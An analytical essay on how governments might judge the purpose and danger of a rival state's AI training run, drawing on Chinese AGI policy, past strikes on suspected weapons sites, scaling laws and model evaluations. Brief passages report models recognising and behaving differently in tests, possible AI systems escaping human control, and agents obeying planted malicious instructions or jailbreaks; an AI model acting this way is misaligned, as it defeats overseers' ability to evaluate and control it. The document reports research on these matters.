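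Intercepted or leaked plans are the most direct evidence of a run's purpose. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke privately to investors, and a transcript leaked. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) treats it as showing that Liang is devoted to building AGI. But Liang was seeking the investors' money, and he had said much the same in public. The China analyst Kyle Chan's newsletter, *High Capacity*, cites a 2024 interview among its examples of Chinese technology leaders speaking openly about pursuing AGI. The leak made Liang's known ambition somewhat more certain, but it could not establish which run would serve that ambition, or what he or his government would do with the result. An agency with a spy in the room would face the same limits, and any document it obtained might have been planted.

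### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Analysts quote official strategy more than any other evidence, yet they draw opposite conclusions from it, partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of documents and concluded that the term usually described a search for more broadly capable AI, not necessarily connected to human-level intelligence.

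Through 2025 most specialists believed that Beijing wanted useful AI throughout the economy and was not racing to AGI. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, described this as adoption over AGI, and in September The Wire China called the race a misleading American narrative. They had good evidence, including the "AI+" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025, with adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets it as a plan to spread AI, without frontier ambitions. The post also cites a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little sign of an AGI effort directed from the top. He acknowledged, however, that he could not see into China's defence sector, where a state planning a strike would most want to look.

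Rinehart reports that in 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a panel why Beijing had not done more to destabilise relations with the United States. Krejsa argued that if Xi Jinping believed American laboratories' claims about AI, he would find even a thin American lead nearly intolerable. One natural answer is that Xi did not believe them. That inference has some force, but a leader who was short of chips and privately alarmed might also have kept quiet while he tried to catch up.

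*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the opposite case from the same kind of document. Johnson traces general intelligence from the State Council's 2017 AI plan through local programmes to the 2025 national plan, and argues that the Communist Party regards frontier research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy. His strongest evidence is that Beijing's city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, and that Shanghai issued a programme in April 2025 that named several branches of AGI research. His evidence about the top leadership is weaker. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI, and he describes Xi's April 2025 remarks as a "tacit endorsement" of it.

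Johnson and Chan even disagree about how to read the measures that Beijing's city government published in 2023 to promote "general" AI. Johnson calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, and points to a passage about exploring new paths toward it. Chan sees ordinary support for compute, data, models and applications, and notes that officials seem to use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. Both can cite the Chinese text, and an intelligence agency could not settle the matter with a better translation, because the officials who drafted the measures may not have distinguished the two meanings themselves.

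The evidence has since moved in Johnson's direction. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points to the national Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. That makes it much harder to translate the Chinese term for AGI as "general-purpose large models". Chinese companies have also grown bolder. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of a dozen specialists Thompson asked in September 2026, told him that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal and that other laboratories discuss self-improving AI on their earnings calls. Chorzempa still described himself as an outlier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, argues that most Chinese firms, with the exceptions of DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete on things other than AGI.

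Public statements in the two countries are also biased in opposite directions. American executives have a financial reason to promise AGI soon. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) argues that Chinese technologists have reason to keep such hopes to themselves, because the Party sees AGI as a possible source of rival power. An analyst who compares the statements without adjusting for this will probably overstate the difference between the countries.

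Chinese researchers may also mean something different by AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes leading scientists who doubt that language models can reach general intelligence, because these models learn words only through their relation to other words, without experience of the world. These scientists look to robots and other "embodied" systems. Zilan Qian, who wrote the ChinaTalk article, suggests that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has, chips in America and factories in China, and that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building. If she is right, analysts who watch the largest training runs might miss the project that matters most to Beijing.

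A government pursuing AGI does not necessarily want it as a weapon. Official Chinese writing in late 2026 dwelt on the risks. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest such language in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers take it as the journal's own view and the warning does not call for slowing down. A government could issue such warnings sincerely and still race, as the American laboratories do.

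Jacob Stokes, writing for CNAS, concludes that China's approach mixes all four of his lenses (ways of interpreting what is happening inside the country). This is probably the most defensible conclusion, but it fits awkwardly with his own scenario exercise because a mixture has no single purpose for an analyst to discover. Different ministries, companies and laboratories may want different things from the same chips. The expert consensus also shifted noticeably in about eighteen months, while a large training run lasts perhaps three months. A government that based a threat on its reading of China's aims in mid-2025 would have had to revise it by the autumn of 2026, perhaps with a run half finished.

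### The suspicion about Beijing Military City

About 20 miles south-west of Beijing, China is building a military complex that covers some 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect it to replace the PLA's existing command centre in the Western Hills. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, proposes that it may also hide such a program. He points out that the site is huge and heavily guarded, that it shows signs of underground construction, and that a nearby lake could cool a data centre and partly hide its heat. The site could also house a run's chips in one place, and a military headquarters would give the builders an excuse for secrecy.

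Webster labels this a possibility. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but adds that a government committed to a covert programme would conceal such evidence. The second remark nearly cancels the first, because if finding chips would confirm the suspicion and finding none can be explained by concealment, no observation can count against it.

An analyst should weigh a search that finds nothing by how often concealment works. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that the complex hides a large AGI project, and thinks such a project would escape public notice four times in five. After a search that finds nothing, the chance should fall to about 8 percent, and each further independent search that finds nothing should lower it again. The analyst can learn more by looking for what is hardest to hide, such as high-voltage lines and substations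 larger than a headquarters would need, or a stream of technicians and spare parts.

Webster's comparison of sizes is also weaker than it looks. He compares the complex with a campus of about 92 acres that Meta is planning in Louisiana, but that figure matches the roughly four million square feet of floor space that Meta announced. The land there covers about 2,250 acres, more than the Chinese site. Most of his remaining points concern what the place could accommodate, and would apply to many large secure installations. A Chinese analyst could build a similar case around the National Security Agency's site in Utah, and it would be stronger because that site is known to be a data centre.

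Governments have acted on judgments of purpose before. Three American and Israeli cases differ in how much the attackers knew about the site itself, and in each the purpose was harder to establish than the physical facts. (Lawyers have disputed the legality of all three.)

### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman. American officials said the factory was helping to produce the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden.

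The physical evidence was one soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. The CIA linked the factory to bin Laden because it believed that he had invested in Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, and that the corporation was involved with the factory. Each connection was plausible, but the argument held only if all of them were true.

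The administration expressed no doubt in public, but according to a 1999 reconstruction by James Risen in the *New York Times*, CIA director George Tenet privately cautioned that analysts could connect bin Laden with the factory only indirectly and by inference. State Department intelligence analysts had also questioned the evidence. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report records the argument for striking. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what the government would say if it spared the factory and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. He plainly thought that wrongly sparing the factory would be far worse than wrongly destroying it. The president's advisers dropped a second Sudanese target, a tannery believed to belong to bin Laden, whose destruction would only have cost him money.

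The case weakened quickly after the attack. American officials had not known that a Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory five months earlier. The Treasury froze his assets, then released them in 1999 when he sued. A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers tested samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA. Engineers and diplomats who knew the plant described an ordinary drug factory that admitted visitors. None of this proves that the soil sample was wrong, and Clinton and his senior advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they stood by their judgment. The Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. It also thought that the nature of the CIA's evidence probably made the government more hesitant to use force against bin Laden later, so an apparent false alarm may have contributed to a more serious failure to act.

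Several of the clues against al-Shifa have equivalents in a data centre. A suspicious trace nearby and a chain of investments resemble Arland's discovery that Belmark's defence ministry had rented the building next door to the firm. Analysts had not even established who owned al-Shifa. With a rented cluster, they would need to identify the owner first, and that still would not tell them who was using it.

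### Al-Kibar, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but did not know what it was for. The photographs showed a reactor vessel and an array of tubes that closely resembled those of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium for bombs.

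The analysts had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a nuclear weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel and no sign of work on a warhead. In a briefing in April 2008, intelligence officials explained that the low confidence reflected the limited evidence. They still thought a weapon was the likely purpose, because the reactor had no power lines to carry electricity, was poorly suited to research and was disguised, but they had inferred this mostly by ruling out alternatives.

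George W. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that this distinction decided the matter for him. He told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies would call the project a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. His vice-president, Dick Cheney, had argued for an American strike. Olmert rejected diplomacy, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

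Syria cleared the ruins, put up a new building there and denied everything. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and in 2025 the agency added slightly to the evidence by reporting uranium particles at one of three other sites it suspected were connected with the reactor. The confident judgment was right and the doubtful one now looks right too, though there is still no public proof of a weapon design.

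Bush and Olmert had essentially the same intelligence but made different decisions. Israel was a few hundred miles away and feared missing a real threat more than an international dispute. Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier on a false estimate and needed a case he could defend in public. He may have given the phrase "low confidence" more weight than intended by his analysts, who believed the conclusion it described. But his reading was not foolish, because a government that must justify itself to others needs evidence it can show them, and an argument by elimination persuades only people who trust the list of alternatives.

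That argument worked unusually well at al-Kibar because a hidden reactor of that type, without power lines, has very few uses. The same argument rules out little when applied to 100,000 GPUs in an unmarked building, which could be used for commercial training, customer service, scientific computing or a secret defence project. Commercial secrecy is enough to explain why the building is unmarked.

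### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders had precise measurements of Iran's enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors reported that, as of 17 May 2025, Iran held 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. By the agency's standard, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had material for about nine. No other country without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to that level, and the civilian justification for it was weak.

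Iran's uranium stockpile did not show whether its leaders intended to build a bomb. In a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with only moderate confidence that it had not restarted. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the old programme. She also described the uranium stockpile as unprecedented. The two statements are consistent, since a state can collect everything it needs for a bomb and postpone the decision to build one for years.

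Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran had made concrete progress on weapon components. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, American officials who had seen Israel's intelligence were not convinced that it showed a decision to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Donald Trump told reporters that he did not care what Gabbard had said and that Iran was very close to having a bomb. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

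Someone can defend the strikes without believing that Khamenei had decided to build a nuclear weapon. On this view, the stockpile itself was the danger, because Iran might complete the last steps too quickly and secretly for anyone to catch. This argument rests on Iran's capability, while much of what the public heard was about its intentions. Critics answer that Iran had been close to a weapon for years without building one, and that bombing might give it the motive it had lacked.

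The June 2025 strikes made it harder to judge Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency could no longer verify where the 60 percent uranium was. American agencies and officials disagreed about the damage, with early estimates of the delay to the program ranging from a few months to two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, this time targeting what *Data Center Warfare* calls "military and senior leaders". They killed Khamenei, whose decision about building a nuclear weapon the agencies had spent two decades trying to judge. Gabbard stated in written testimony the following month that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the June strikes.

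The purpose of an AI training run is in one respect harder to judge than that of Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium to the nearest 100 grams, and the level of enrichment gave some indication of how far Iran had gone beyond civilian needs. The amount of compute used in a training run gives no similar indication, since an extra 10²⁵ FLOP is as useful for a better coding assistant as for a better weapon. Any country with a large commercial AI industry will therefore look somewhat like Iran in early 2025, when it had the means to build a weapon and its intentions were disputed, whether or not the country's leaders have ever considered a weapon.

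## Judging how dangerous the model will be

Suppose Arland has answered the first two questions. Its analysts know that the Belmark firm's run will use 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the firm really does want a coding assistant to sell to businesses. They still need to know whether the assistant will be able to break into a power grid. Spies usually try to learn something that somebody on the other side already knows, but nobody, including the firm, knows this yet because the model is unfinished.

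### When anyone can test a model

Developers build a leading model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as programming or maths problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers then connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. They can run capability evaluations on a partly trained copy, but the results apply only to that copy, not to the finished model.

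The later stages of training can greatly change what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two did about equally well in pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from RL. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while o3 solved more than 90 percent. A foreign agency that had stolen and tested GPT-4o's pretrained parameters would have badly underestimated what OpenAI could make from parameters of that quality.

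*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as better prompting, access to tools and extra training on a narrow task. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Anyone who has the model can apply them long after the training run has ended.

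The amount of computation a model uses to answer also matters. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a model can't do many tasks at low reasoning effort but can do them with enough computing power to think them through. A model may therefore fail a test only because the tester gave it too little computing power.

A state considering force therefore faces a timing problem. To prevent the model from existing, it must strike before the run ends, when even the developer can test only a half-trained copy. Tests can reveal much more once the model is finished, but by then its owners can copy the parameters to another site in an afternoon, so bombing the data centre no longer removes the model.

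### What scaling laws predict

Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error, or loss (sometimes called log-perplexity), quite well. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. Researchers run the model on some text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave the right token a probability of 40 percent every time would have a loss of 0.92.

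In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known version of this scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A run uses roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. If a developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.85 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.80 at 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining removable error. Later researchers refitted the data and got different constants, so the figures are illustrative, but the smooth decline has held up well.

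Arland's analysts could therefore make a fair guess at the loss of a Belmark model from its compute, but they want to know whether the model threatens power grids. OpenAI has published its models' loss on a sample of its own code, which *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) puts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. (The sample differs from DeepMind's, so these numbers do not fit the formula above.) The typical probability given to the right token thus rose from 37 to 40 percent. Nobody could have worked out from this that GPT-4 would pass the American bar exam, which GPT-3.5 had failed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that not one person on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

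Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that breaking into a grid takes 50 steps and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 200. At 97 percent per step it succeeds in 22 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent in 61 percent. The skill at each step has improved gradually, while the ability that worries Arland has gone from negligible to alarming. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. A developer can measure the separate steps and see a dangerous ability approaching, but a foreign analyst has no model to measure. Even developers are not confident of seeing it in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly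 with scale.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from pretraining, a simpler process that researchers understand less well. If he is right, developers mostly discover what their models can do rather than design it.

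In an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) examined the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines and found a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Under scaling laws, one would expect the decline to slow, since each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the last.

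Several explanations fit the record. AI may be speeding up research at OpenAI, in which case the fast decline could continue. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) proposes the more mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the larger computers it had built in the meantime. Much of the acceleration would then be catching up. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. Each explanation implies a different estimate for the next model, and people who have the numbers have not settled which is right.

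An outsider without the numbers would be worse off. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside the company can use the record to convert an estimate of compute into an estimate of loss. Arland would in any case need Belmark's record, not OpenAI's.

Loss would also have been a poor warning sign for most of the period. According to Mowshowitz, it barely changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and it is about the same for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. In those years OpenAI's progress came mostly from training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026),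 now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on RL at all. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's view, a limit based on loss alone would give developers a reason to get more out of RL instead.

### Compute as a rough filter

Compute predicts danger only through its effect on loss, so if loss is a weak guide to danger, compute must be a weaker one. There is still a reasonable case for compute thresholds, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before they begin, and outsiders can partly check the figure. The models with the broadest abilities have also tended to be among the largest of their time. The European Union's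 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer that crosses either threshold by mistake has to do some extra testing and paperwork.

The main argument against them is that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, which is also a problem for the treaty ceilings. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. These estimates are very uncertain, and relaxing some of their statistical assumptions can shift them by nearly an order of magnitude. Suppose that Arland chose its limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP because a model needs that much today to break into a grid unaided. The table shows what a model with the same ability would need later, assuming a ninety-day run on the same chips as in the earlier estimates.

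| Years from now | Compute, falling threefold a year | Power | Compute, falling tenfold a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 95 MW | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 95 MW |
| 1 | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 MW | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 MW |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 MW | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 MW |

Satellites begin to miss sites at about 10 megawatts, so Arland has about two years at the slower rate, or one at the faster rate, before a run it considers dangerous becomes hard to find. Defenders of compute limits can reply that better algorithms also help the largest runs, so the newest abilities will probably still appear first in the biggest data centres. That is more reassuring to a state that fears a rival's lead than to one that fears a particular ability.

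Developers can also reach a given capability with less compute of their own. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefiting from the compute someone else used to build it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) notes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of distilling their models. A newer model can also be stronger despite using less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Pruet and colleagues list the compute needed to reach key capability thresholds among the open questions that matter for security, even though they work at a company with far better data on this than any intelligence agency.

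A compute limit can work as a filter despite all this, because somebody examines the model before anything serious happens. Suppose Belmark completes twenty runs a year above Arland's limit, and one of them produces a model that can break into a power grid while the other nineteen are harmless. An inspector could identify the dangerous model in a few weeks, but a pilot sent to bomb every run above the limit could not tell them apart.

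### What evaluators learn with access

METR's evaluations show that much doubt remains even when evaluators can test a finished model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities because it had run out of hard enough tasks. For the successor, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, a completed questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and ten business days of access to the model, but still called its assessment preliminary.

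The organisation's best-known measure has the same weakness. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, admitted in March that this already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, more than twice the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the rate of doubling hardly changes under different assumptions, but a single model's horizon can shift by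 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A state deciding about one training run needs the figure for a single model, which is the less reliable of the two. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

Two further METR reviews concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards and training. They called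 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An agency that stole a Belmark firm's complete internal safety report would be in about the same position as these reviewers, except that it could not ask the firm questions or be sure the document was genuine. It might learn that the current model was probably safe, but it would learn much less about the next one, because reassurance based on a model's limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow.

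The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI's role in speeding up AI research and drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. In the review, published in November, METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic staff and outside experts had looked at much of the same evidence and could not agree on whether the models had crossed it. A companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, so outside readers cannot check the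 reasoning.

Developers are also sometimes surprised by what their own models can do. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its Mythos model. Anthropic, which they criticize harshly, gave a similar account, saying that it had not trained Mythos specifically to hack and that the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The invented Belmark firm could easily make the same discovery with its coding assistant.

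Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR's *Notes* describes how recent models increasingly distinguish tests of their conduct from tests of their ability. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove.

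An outsider could instead wait for signs of trouble once a model is in use. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* and listed 12 observable traces that an AI system operating outside human control might leave, such as unexpected connections to other computers or odd behaviour in conversations that users publish. They think such monitoring is worth building, but conclude that public evidence alone is too slow and uncertain to catch such a system as it escapes. The most revealing traces are often in the private logs of developers and cloud companies, and for a Belmark model those companies would be in Belmark.

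### Tests of particular harms

General measures of ability don't show whether a model could help someone do damage. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that together imitated rebuilding a virus from its genetic code. A randomly chosen half could consult AI models, while the others had only ordinary internet resources. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference that was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

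Written tests had suggested much greater danger. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reports that o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took a test on troubleshooting laboratory work. An intelligence analyst who relied on that score could have reported that the model would let amateurs make viruses, a false alarm for the models of that summer. METR found a similar gap between test results and practical use in software, where maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a standard test.

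The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. It could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people in either group finished the core tasks, and it did not test experts, who might benefit more from the same advice. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, newer models had overtaken the mid-2025 models they tested. A foreign government could repeat such a trial only with a model it can use, so for an unfinished run it has only earlier models' scores on written tests. Those scores exaggerated the danger in this case and may understate it in another.

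To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

The model now fails about twice as often, which helps, but it kept most of its hacking skill. Much of hacking is presumably ordinary knowledge of how software works, which a developer cannot remove and still sell a coding model. More troubling for outsiders, choices about training data barely affect a run's size or power draw. Two runs that look identical from a satellite could produce models whose hacking scores differ by ten points because one team filtered its data, or by more if the other team deliberately added attack material.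 The world knows what Moonshot did because the company announced it. Anyone who had judged the danger of K3.1 Pro by testing its predecessor would have expected it to be mediocre at hacking.

### Testing a rival's models

The US government does test Chinese models once they are public. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reported on three models from DeepSeek. Its staff downloaded the parameters, ran the models on their own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model led on nearly all the benchmarks, and on software engineering and hacking it solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

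CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse. Agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In May 2026 the centre judged a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the American frontier.

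These tests establish a minimum, because a developer can do at least as much as its published models can. They also support a rough method of forecasting. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, told the commission in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. An analyst could therefore estimate what a Chinese run will produce by looking at what the leading American models could do about half a year earlier. For commercial models, this is probably the best forecast available.

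The method works only for models that developers choose to publish. A company may keep its strongest model to itself, as Anthropic did with the system its August report calls Model 2. It may filter the training data or add safeguards before release, as Moonshot did, and keep the unfiltered version inside the company. A defence ministry would have no reason to publish its model, and a secret project could pull ahead without changing the measured lag of eight months. The runs that a government would most want to stop are therefore the least likely to produce a model that CAISI can download.

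Beijing has the same difficulty, made worse by having less access to the other side's models. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations that were using it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Lohn said China could not try it and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. American officials can download the best public Chinese models and study them for as long as they like, but the leading American companies mostly do not publish their models' parameters, and they block their services in China. Chinese analysts also cannot forecast from anything like the half-year lag, because no other country's models are ahead of the American ones.

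A Chinese planner in the spring of 2026 had Anthropic's announcement, some press coverage and whatever China's spies had found. If the planner believed the company's description, a rival had just acquired a tool that could find unknown weaknesses in China's networks faster than China could repair them. The planner could also have dismissed the announcement as marketing, as many people in both countries had dismissed earlier claims about AI. No test China could run itself would have shown which reading was right.

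## How the estimate of Iraq's weapons went wrong

In 2002, American intelligence agencies had to judge what weapons Iraq might be hiding. They had few sources inside the country and strongly feared being surprised, and nearly all their important judgments were wrong. Their mistakes are unusually well documented because the United States then occupied and searched Iraq, and official inquiries in Washington and London reviewed the secret files.

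The agencies had good grounds for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. In November 1990 analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that they had missed most of a large nuclear programme. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to biological weapons it had concealed. Saddam stopped cooperating with United Nations inspectors in 1998, and one senior policymaker said the agencies were "running on fumes" after that.

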